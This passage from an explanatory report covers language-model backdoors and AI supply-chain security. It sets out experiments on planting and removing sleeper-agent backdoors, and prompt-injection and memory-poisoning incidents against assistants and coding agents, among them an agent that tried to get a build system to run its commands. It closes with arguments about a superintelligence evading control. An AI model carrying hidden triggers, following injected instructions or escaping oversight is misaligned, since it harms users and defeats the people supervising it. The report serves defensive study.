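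The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For the "distilled" models, they took the normal training answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that calculate each adjustment to the weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
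| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. But a 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, describes planting and removing backdoors almost instantly in other small models, so model size alone is a poor guide to whether a repair will work.

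A backdoor that seems to have been removed can return. When the researchers retrained a pirate-talking model to talk normally, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. A customer who fine-tuned such a model for a new job might restore the backdoor by accident. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training but returned as the same training continued. Successful removal also lowered performance fairly substantially on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the researchers expected further training to recover most of the loss.

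### Searching inside the model

Adversarial training can fail because its search for bad prompts misses the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training avoids searching for text. It looks for a disturbance to the model's internal activations that produces a particular kind of bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In simplified form, it alternates between two steps:

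$$
\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\, \log p_{\theta}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x, \delta), \qquad
\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \log p_{\theta}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x, \delta^{*})
$$

Here $x$ is a request, $\delta$ is the disturbance, and $y_{\text{bad}}$ and $y_{\text{safe}}$ are the unwanted and wanted answers. The defender hopes that $\delta^{*}$ resembles the change that the unknown trigger causes. They don't need to know the trigger, but they must guess the payload to choose $y_{\text{bad}}$.

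BEEAR, a 2024 method, works in much this way. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B models with backdoors that made them stop refusing harmful requests. BEEAR cut the success rate of a random-string trigger from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's score on a standard conversation test fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, 58.6% of attacks still worked. The team was comparing BEEAR with its own method, so another team might have tuned BEEAR better.

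### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues' method for removing a backdoor starts by adding another one with a known trigger. They had found that different triggers with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Training the model to ignore the known trigger might therefore also weaken the unknown one.

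The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 examples that pair a chosen trigger with the suspected payload, plus 200 refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 examples that pair the same trigger with a refusal. Both rounds together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with the range of conversation scores in the last column.

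| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Planted backdoor, then removal | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

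The method cut success rates from 55–93% to 0–7% across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The conversation score barely changed for Llama and Qwen but fell by 10% to 13% for Mistral.

The method depends heavily on guessing the payload correctly. When the planted backdoor made the model insult its user and the unknown one switched off refusals, the unknown backdoor still worked 62% of the time on Llama, 48% on Qwen, and about as often as before on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

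Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same approach on agents, with payloads such as deleting a file or transferring money. Their defender knew neither the trigger nor the payload. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Among the rest, the most common outcome was rerouting, where the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor worked in fewer than 5% of triggered trials after the defender trained the planted one away. When this training taught the agent simply to continue the user's task, success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

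Removal with mismatched payloads worked here but mostly failed for Iwahana and colleagues. One possible reason is that all of Huang and colleagues' backdoors had the same form. Each model learned to announce that it had recognised the trigger and then make a tool call. A real attacker would have no reason to include the announcement, and the method might work less well without it.

When a model contained two to four of an attacker's backdoors, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Removing the defender's backdoor then brought 19 of 21 original backdoors below the 5% level. Huang and colleagues also examined the internals of one repaired agent that behaved normally when it met the trigger. Its middle layers still showed traces of recognising the trigger, which suggests that the repair had disconnected the payload without erasing everything the model had learned.

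### Pruning neurons

A defender can also edit the weights that carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method called DeCNIP, which first searches for short strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without those strings. In its main test, neuron $j$ counts as critical if

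$$
A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{normal}}[j] > \eta
\quad \text{and} \quad
\frac{A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{normal}}[j]}{A_{\text{normal}}[j]} > \lambda
$$

where $A_{\text{trig}}$ and $A_{\text{normal}}$ are the average activities with and without the string, both positive, and the defender sets the thresholds $\eta$ and $\lambda$. A second test catches neurons whose activity changes sign. DeCNIP then multiplies the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

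On five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this cut the average success rate of the attackers' original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. The worst result was 10.5%, on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-70B, the average fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The smaller models often kept more than 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and general instructions. The backdoors tested included some that attackers had made by editing weights directly.

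The experiments covered only backdoors that switch off refusals. The researchers also set one search threshold at 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

A backdoor may share parts of a model with ordinary abilities, which makes it difficult to choose what to edit. *LLM Forensics* studied models whose trigger switched them from English to French or German. Earlier work had traced the French trigger through a bottleneck in the model with 8 billion weights, but disrupting the whole bottleneck could also damage normal abilities. Turning off selected features was more precise and reduced triggered switches to French by up to 79 percentage points, but turning off features that only detected the trigger rarely worked.

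### TrojAI's results

The TrojAI programme scored repairs by how much they reduced the attack and how much normal performance they kept. Reese and colleagues call the combined score fidelity:

$$
\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}
$$

ASR is the attack success rate. A perfect repair scores 1, and a repair that destroys the model scores 0 even though the backdoor no longer works.

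In a test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning left an attack success rate of 24%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for clean models pruned the same way. A network that corrected the classifier's activations reduced attack success to 7%, and the corresponding accuracies were 96% and 98%. However, it needed 300 clean reference images, and it corrected the activations separately for each incoming image, so the backdoor remained in the stored weights.

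Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance was still an unsolved problem. The 2026 methods for language models score better than simple pruning, but they don't overturn this conclusion, because each works best under conditions that a defender can't check, such as having guessed the payload correctly. Huang and colleagues also cite recent work on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of later fine-tuning.

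### Why 2% may still be too high

Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 99% to 2% and keeps 97% of the model's accuracy. Its fidelity would be about 0.95. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$
P = 1 - (1-q)^{n}
$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q = 0.02$, an attacker has about a 51% chance of at least one success after 35 attempts, 87% after 100 and 99% after 228. One success is enough for a payload such as leaking a password. If requests cost almost nothing and failed attempts look like ordinary use, the repair delays the attack by perhaps a few hours.

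Real attempts may not be independent. Iwahana and colleagues tested 99 harmful requests, so a 2% success rate means that two worked. Repeating one of the other 97 might never succeed, but an attacker could try different requests until one did. Even a result of 0 out of 99 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Measuring a backdoor's success rate requires the trigger. The researchers could report a fall from 84% to 1% because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A company that repairs a downloaded model without knowing the trigger can check whether the model still does its job, but it can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

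### Repair or replace

If a trusted copy exists, replacing the model is usually safer than repairing it. Suppose a company finds a backdoor in a compressed model from an unknown account. It can download the original developer's weights, verify the files and do the compression itself. This removes anything the account added, even if nobody finds the trigger. The company loses any fine-tuning it did on the bad copy, and it must check its own training examples before repeating that work, since they may have been the source of the backdoor. If the model runs an agent, the company must also restore the agent's memory, credentials and configuration separately.

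Sometimes a company has no trusted copy of the model. Every official copy contains the backdoor if the original developer planted it or if it came from poisoned web pages in the pretraining data. A company also lacks a trusted copy if it can't establish which model its own was derived from. It could switch to a model from an unrelated developer, but both developers may have trained on the same poisoned pages. Training a new model on vetted data would be more thorough, but few companies can afford to do this for a large language model.

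A company that has to keep the suspect model should still repair it, because lowering the backdoor's success rate gives an attacker fewer chances and some repair methods take only minutes. It should then assume the backdoor is still there. It could monitor the model with activation probes, and it should keep the model away from secrets and irreversible actions.

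## Which security engineering practices reduce the risk?

Limits on what an AI system can do reduce the risk most, because they work even if nobody finds the backdoor. A company also needs an accurate record of the components it runs. Engineers can use that record to detect a substituted file and, after an attack, to work out what to replace, but it can't show that a model is safe.

### Hashes and pinned versions

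A company can record the cryptographic hash of the model it tested and refuse to load any file whose hash doesn't match. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release.

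A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one originally hashed, but that file may already have been compromised. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which security agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that such checks do not cover changes made before publication.

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component. Pinning a version label is not enough, because attackers can move the label, as they did when they compromised Trivy. A project that had pinned the hash would have rejected the new file. The drawback is that a pinned component gets no security fixes until someone reviews the update and changes the pin.

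Matsuoka recommends pinning the model and everything around it that shapes the agent's behaviour, including adapters, prompt templates, the harness, plugins, skills, tool descriptions and an approved copy of the agent's memory. He would treat a change to any of these as a new release that needs a security review. He includes tool descriptions because an MCP server can show the company a harmless description for approval and replace it later.

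### Signatures

An intruder who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it too. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. For a model that consists of files $f_1$ to $f_n$, the calculation is

$$
m = \bigl(H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n)\bigr), \qquad
\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{\text{private}}(m), \qquad
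\operatorname{Verify}_{\text{public}}(m, \sigma) = \text{valid or invalid}
$$

$H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the list of hashes and $\sigma$ is the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid $\sigma$, but anyone can check it.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Developers can use it with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the signer's identity, such as an email account or an automated build job, and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It also records each signature in a public log, so developers who monitor the log can notice signatures that nobody at their company made.

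Checking a model's signature does not test how the model behaves. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and signs the result, every customer's check will return "valid". A valid signature proves only who controlled the signing key or account, as was also true of the backdoored XZ Utils releases.

### Build provenance

A build's provenance record lists the source code used, the service that ran the build and the file produced. The usual framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its first build level, a record exists but may be easy to forge. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents build steps from accessing its signing key.

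If LiteLLM had published records of each package's source and build service, customers who required those records would have rejected the malicious versions, which the attackers uploaded directly to the package index. But the attackers had also run code inside LiteLLM's build system. If they had altered the package there, its record could have named the correct source and build service even though the package was malicious.

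The provenance of model weights is harder to check than that of ordinary software, which can often be rebuilt from source and verified by comparing hashes. Retraining a large model costs too much, and small differences in how chips order their arithmetic usually change the weights anyway. A record of the training data is still useful. ETSI's standard recommends noting at least the source of each item, such as a page's web address, and when the developer collected it. If researchers later report a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it was in the training set. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

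### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. An AI version adds items such as models and datasets. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require both kinds from suppliers and to maintain their own. Chu has published a format for an agent bill of materials and a program that checks whether a file follows it.

A bill of materials records only what the supplier declared. It can omit a component that the supplier forgot, and an accurate entry for a model doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. It is mainly useful after someone else has discovered a problem. LiteLLM reached Callum McMahon's machine as a dependency of a code editor plugin, so a company that searched only for software it had chosen to install could have missed it. With a complete bill of materials for every machine, the company could have found the affected ones by searching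 for two version numbers. The build process has to generate the list automatically each time, because a list that staff maintain by hand soon becomes out of date.

### File formats that cannot run code

Safer model formats, of which Safetensors is the best known, store arrays of numbers and a little descriptive text, without program instructions. This removes the danger that loading a model will run harmful code. Matsuoka cites a report from the security company JFrog, which found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded it. NCSC-NZ recommends safer formats wherever possible and says that they rarely have significant disadvantages.

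Weights in a safe format can still contain a backdoor. Other files in the same download, such as a chat template or a Python script that the model needs, can also be dangerous. Loading software often has a setting that lets scripts from the model's publisher run, and a company should leave it off.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

A developer's build system needs permission to publish new releases. Storing a permanent password there, as LiteLLM did, lets anyone who copies it publish for months. With PyPI's trusted publishing, the build system instead proves its identity and receives a token that expires after 15 minutes.

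This makes a stolen token almost useless the next day, but an intruder running code during a build may be able to use or request a token at that moment. The publishing step should therefore run separately from the scanners and tests. The token's permissions also matter. In July 2025, according to Matsuoka, an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add malicious instructions to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon's build process then included them in an official release. The instructions were for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and they failed only because of a syntax error.

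### Checking actions

Even with all these records, the approved model may itself be backdoored. A company can prepare for this by putting a broker between the model and its tools. The broker is an ordinary program that compares each proposed action with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted addresses. Matsuoka argues that this lets the company check whether it permits each operation instead of trying to determine whether the model has a hidden malicious rule, which nobody can do reliably.

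Filters that try to recognise malicious text are much weaker. Matsuoka cites tests in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. The attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although many of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A defence tested only against a fixed list of old attacks may therefore do badly against an attacker who has studied it.

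Two research systems, CaMeL and Progent, apply security checks outside the model. CaMeL separates the user's instructions from outside material and tracks where each piece of data may go. Progent enforces detailed rules that a company writes for tool calls. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking jobs, while maintaining its security guarantee. Some of the other tasks might have failed without CaMeL too, so the loss of usefulness it causes may be smaller than a third. Both systems also need people to write good rules and correctly identify which inputs to trust.

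### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. Matsuoka states the benefit formally. In simplified notation, if $k$ is an agent's set of permissions and $\mathcal{R}(k)$ is the set of actions it can carry out with them, then

$$
k' \subseteq k \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathcal{R}(k') \subseteq \mathcal{R}(k)
$$

Removing permissions can't give an agent new powers. This holds only if every action passes through a check that the agent can't alter or avoid. A list of permissions in the agent's prompt isn't such a check, because the model that interprets it may be compromised.

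An agent's permissions matter even if its model has no backdoor. In August 2025, attackers put malware into Nx, a set of programming tools. Matsuoka reports that the malware looked for coding agents already installed on a victim's machine and tried to use them to find sensitive files, starting them with settings that skipped the usual permission prompts. The attack did not rely on a backdoor in the agents' models, so scanning the models for one would not have detected it.

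Giving an AI system access to both secrets and the outside world is especially dangerous. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. A single incoming email could make Copilot retrieve confidential material and send it out in a web request. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it, and knew of no attack on a customer. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research tool, sent data from a user's Gmail account to an outside address. Those requests left from the provider's servers, where a customer's firewall could not see or block them, so the customer's remaining option is to limit what a hosted agent can read.

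A sandbox stopped every infection in the AgentWorm tests, and a real attack provides further evidence that isolation can contain an intruder. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an agent obtained tokens that let it write to source code repositories. It then proposed a code change to get the company's automated build system to run the agent's commands. Matsuoka reports that Hugging Face's execution rules blocked the dangerous part of this attempt. The company's investigation found no sign that altered models, datasets or packages had reached the public.

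### Memory and logs

An agent's memory needs the same kind of protection as its program files. Matsuoka cites an experiment on poisoned documents in which one model stored the attacker's false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Once an agent had retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests.

One recommendation is to record the origin and author of every memory an AI agent stores, and to let memories from untrusted sources expire. Outside material should never create a memory that changes the agent's rules or grants permission. An agent could then remember from a web page that a library has a new function, but not that the security team approved skipping a check. If a retrieved memory leads to a serious action, the broker that controls the agent's actions should ask for permission again. A false but ordinary-looking fact could still get through.

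Logs should go to storage where the agent can add entries but can't alter or delete them. Useful entries include the model version, the prompt, each proposed action, the broker's decision and the network destination. Logs don't stop an attack, and they help only if somebody reads them. ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them.

### Recovery

Recovery has to cover every place where an implant can persist. In May 2026, malware in about 323 npm packages added commands to the settings of coding agents and code editors. When a user started a session, these commands restarted the malware's password search and copied themselves into other projects. A company that reinstalled the packages but kept those settings would still have been infected.

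The recovery procedure in Matsuoka therefore begins by taking away the agents' powers, which the company can do before it knows where the implant is:

1. Revoke credentials, block outbound traffic, stop agents from forwarding messages or synchronising memory, and make shared storage read-only.
2. Save the external logs and record hashes of everything in the system, including templates, startup files, plugins, memory and search indexes.
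3. Rebuild each of these from a protected source. Memory has to come from records whose origin the company knows, because an old backup may contain the implant.
4. Issue new credentials, run test jobs, and restore network access gradually, while keeping other agents from sending back infected data.

Attackers may also target the backups. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through 796 npm packages in November 2025, was written to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. At least one backup should therefore be offline or under an account that no ordinary agent can use. The company also needs to practise restoring it, since an untested backup may not work.

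### Which controls block every route

Matsuoka analyses which controls would prevent a hidden rule from destroying data across many systems. In his model, such destruction requires six conditions: someone has planted a rule, the rule survives until it is needed, something triggers it, the agent has authority to act, the agent can reach valuable data, and the company fails to contain the damage and recover.

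To reach many agents, the attack also needs a popular model or plugin that carries the rule, a rule planted later in shared memory, or a worm. The first two require a widely sent message to trigger the rule.

A minimal cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route, but only if the company removes all of them. Each of the six shared conditions is such a set by itself, but the company can remove some more reliably than others. Ruling out the implant, its survival or its trigger means finding something hidden. The company controls the other three. It can withhold authority to delete data, put the data out of reach or keep protected backups, and enforce each with ordinary software and hardware.

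Controls on how the attack spreads work only in combination. Blocking both the triggering messages and the spread between agents is sufficient. The alternative is to check every release, control everything that agents write to persistent storage, and block the spread between agents.

| Control on its own | Route that stays open |
|---|---|
| Checking released models and plugins | An attacker plants the rule later, in a shared memory |
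| Filtering triggering messages | Infected agents pass the attack to others |
| Blocking messages between agents | A popular model carries the rule, and a mass email triggers it |

Protected backups keep the first deletion from becoming a permanent loss across the company, though they don't undo it. They don't help with a stolen password, because a backup can't make it secret again. To prevent leaks, a company has to remove one of the five conditions in Matsuoka's separate analysis, such as access to the secret or a way to send it out.

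This logic applies to complete controls, but real controls have gaps. Two incomplete controls can still provide more protection together than either does alone if they fail for different reasons. The added protection is much smaller if one administrator's account can both change the broker's rules and erase the backups.

Chu gives another reason to spread controls across the system. He divides an agent system into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a scan of the weights won't find a false note in memory. He combined the layers with four timescales and found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations, three of which already had documented attacks. He classified the papers by himself and cautions that his counts could be off by one. His theorem is about detection, so it doesn't weaken the case for a broker,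 which can block a forbidden action without detecting the cause.

### One coding agent, control by control

Suppose the fictional company gives its coding agent a shell, internet access, shared memory and a channel to other agents. The agent can read the database password, publish packages and delete cloud storage. The table lists what each control would add.

| Control | What it blocks | Cost | Remaining risk |
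|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned, signed components | Substituted models, packages and tool descriptions | Someone reviews every update | A component that was malicious when the company approved it |
| Separate service for database access | Theft of the database password | Another service to maintain | Misuse of the queries that the service allows |
| Sandbox that resets after each job | Lasting changes to startup files | Slower starts, and files to copy in and out | A flaw in the sandbox, or harmful files that staff copy out |
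| List of permitted addresses | Most leaks and downloads of attackers' scripts | Builds fail when they need a new address | Leaks through permitted services, such as a code host |
| Checked memory writes | False notes that claim approval or change rules | The agent learns less from earlier jobs | Plausible false facts |
| Fixed-format messages between agents | Most instructions that a worm would spread | Less flexible cooperation | Harmful content in a permitted field |
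| Approval for publishing and deletion | Malicious releases and mass deletion | Staff time and delays | A tired reviewer approves a bad request |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | Destruction of evidence | Storage, and sensitive text to protect | Nobody reads them in time |
| Offline backups under a separate account | Permanent loss of data | Storage and regular practice | Recent work, and anything already stolen |

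The company should probably start with the database service, the list of addresses, and the limits on publishing and deletion. These address the worst things this agent could do, whether the cause is a backdoor, prompt injection, or an honest mistake. Pinning is also easy enough to do early. Checks on memory take more design work, so the company could switch off shared memory until the checks are ready.

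The agent should need human approval for only a few actions. If it proposes 400 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to judge, reviewing them all takes 200 minutes, and the reviewer will soon start approving without looking. If only actions that involve publishing, deletion or a new address need approval, and there are ten of those a day, the review takes five minutes.

None of these controls stops the agent from writing bad code, which is the hardest risk to remove here because the company can't forbid a coding agent to change code. Exploitable code like that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments would leave the sandbox through the approved route, so the company still needs tests and human review before it releases the code. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* mentions another option from official guidance, requiring several agents to agree before an action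 goes ahead. This helps less if they all run the same model, since one trigger could affect every vote.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* provides a shared vocabulary and describes voluntary mitigations. Other agencies build on it. NCSC-NZ, for instance, links data poisoning to five of NIST's attack codes but gives none to poor-quality data, because that is not an intentional attack. In July 2024, NIST also published SP 800-218A, a voluntary profile of its Secure Software Development Framework for AI developers. It supplements the framework's general advice with AI-specific tasks, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use.

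The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have issued several guides with foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere. A second guide, issued in May 2025, aims to keep the data behind AI models trustworthy and resistant to tampering, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The March 2026 supply-chain guidance advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it.

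The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the guide most relevant to the coding agent. CISA (2026) and its partner agencies, together representing five countries, announced it on 1 May. According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend trusted registries for outside components, lists of approved tools, and bills of materials for agent systems. They also want operators to monitor tool calls, memory and internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes the guide's statement that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

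Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports a stricter recommendation that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that can publish packages and read a production password does not meet that standard. The advice is sensible, but many companies buy coding agents to work on important software, so they are likely to depend on the other controls.

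The ETSI standard sets out 13 principles, covering AI systems from design to disposal. It requires operators and developers to keep an inventory of their components and the connections between them, to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to repeat evaluations on released models before using them. It recommends, but does not require, being able to restore a known good state. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text nationally and withdraw conflicting standards. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

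### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a regulated product. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *AI Act including cybersecurity requirement for Article 6(1) high-risk AI systems*, providers must design these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or performance, including by manipulating datasets or poisoning models.

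That summary gives 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law from July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2028. The law also moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The article therefore did not yet apply to either group in late 2026. It would usually not cover a company's internal coding agent.

The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, according to iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*.

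The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check the outside components they use, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, and prepare a bill of materials.

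The bill of materials has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components a product uses directly. This minimum would have missed cases like McMahon's, because a list of only the components he or his company had chosen could have included the plugin but not LiteLLM.

### Adoption, and the problem of paperwork

The few available measurements suggest that many people leave basic protections off. One example is the OpenClaw configurations that left the sandbox off. Matsuoka also reports that the AgentWorm researchers examined 393 user-shared templates for setting an agent's personality, and none told the agent to protect its core configuration from changes requested by other agents. PyPI's estimate for LiteLLM shows that pinning is also far from universal. These measurements can't provide an industry-wide adoption rate because they cover only one agent program and one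 package, both of which drew attention because of security problems. None of them measures model signing.

Laws and standards could raise these numbers, but critics worry that audits will reward documents instead of security. The rules give this concern some support. ETSI lets operators use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if they can justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to compliance with the AI Act, includes a yes-or-no check on whether an organisation has completed and recorded its robustness tests, so a company whose system did badly in those tests could still truthfully answer yes.

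Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that policies show only what a company intends, while tests provide evidence. The argument is sound, although Synack sells security testing and so benefits from this conclusion. It applies only partly to the standards, since ETSI requires security tests before release and allows weak components only if the company assesses the risk and adds other protections. Documents also have some practical value, because a company without an inventory can't know what to rebuild after an attack.

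Audits should test whether the system can block a harmful action or recover from it. Matsuoka distinguishes four possible outcomes of a test: the agent recognises the attack, the agent refuses the instruction, the broker blocks the action, or the system recovers without loss. Only the last two count if the model may be compromised, because a backdoored model could recognise and refuse attacks in every test, then fail to do so when triggered. An auditor can check the last two without knowing the trigger by taking the place of the compromised agent, with its credentials and inside its sandbox, and trying to read the password, contact an unlisted address and delete a backup.

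## How does the risk compare with that of an autonomous superintelligence?

Supply-chain attacks are the more likely danger in the next few years, and the evidence for them is much stronger. An autonomous superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and pursues its own goals, could do far worse and possibly permanent damage, but nobody has built one. People who accept all of this can still disagree about which problem deserves priority, because that also depends on probabilities nobody can measure and on how much good each kind of work would do. The two problems also overlap, most clearly when someone secretly trains a model to serve their own interests.

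### The case for putting supply-chain security first

This argument has three premises:

1. The attacks need no new AI capability.
2. Some of them have already happened.
3. Known defences would prevent or limit many of them, and organisations under-use those defences.

The general outlook behind it comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades because institutions adopted them slowly. They expect people to remain in control of AI, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has predicted. Supply-chain security fits that advice well, although it isn't their main subject.

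The claim that no new capability is needed holds for the attack on LiteLLM, which depended on a stolen publishing credential. But LiteLLM and the other confirmed attacks involved ordinary malicious code, not hidden rules in a model's weights, so they support the claim only for the first kind of attack. The distinction matters less to a company choosing its defences, since limits on what an agent can do help against both.

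Defenders can also learn from past attacks by counting the victims and testing whether a control helps. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicts that integrity, the assurance that nobody has improperly changed data or a system, will matter more than confidentiality and availability, the other two traditional aims of security. But a record of frequent, moderate losses is weak evidence about rare disasters, just as a city learns almost nothing about earthquakes from weekly fires. Supporters of the argument can accept this and still say that defenders should use the controls they know work.

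Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes nearly the same point about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said that the tools and standards needed to resist AI-powered attacks already exist and only the urgency is new. His advice includes taking systems off the internet that don't need to be on it, fixing vulnerabilities within hours and keeping tested backups.

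If the defences already exist, though, a researcher could sensibly choose to work on an unsolved problem instead, where they might do more good. A company still has good reason to run its coding agent in a sandbox, and regulators can influence the adoption of such defences more easily than they can produce a theory of machine goals. Some supply-chain problems are also unsolved, such as showing that a large language model contains no backdoor.

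### The case for putting superintelligence first

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Training could give a very capable system harmful goals that nobody planted.
2. Such a system could outperform the people and software meant to contain it.
3. The harm could be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the failure and try again.

Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for the risk from autonomous superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily be benevolent. He also argued that almost any goal would give the system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal.

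Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust a model's weights until its behaviour looks right, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, though humans later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

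Emergent misalignment shows that training can produce tendencies that nobody planted. But the affected models gave bad answers only some of the time, the rate changed with the wording of the question, and none was shown to pursue one aim consistently for months. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers now train models on long, difficult tasks, which reward persistence. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future models that existing experiments can't confirm.

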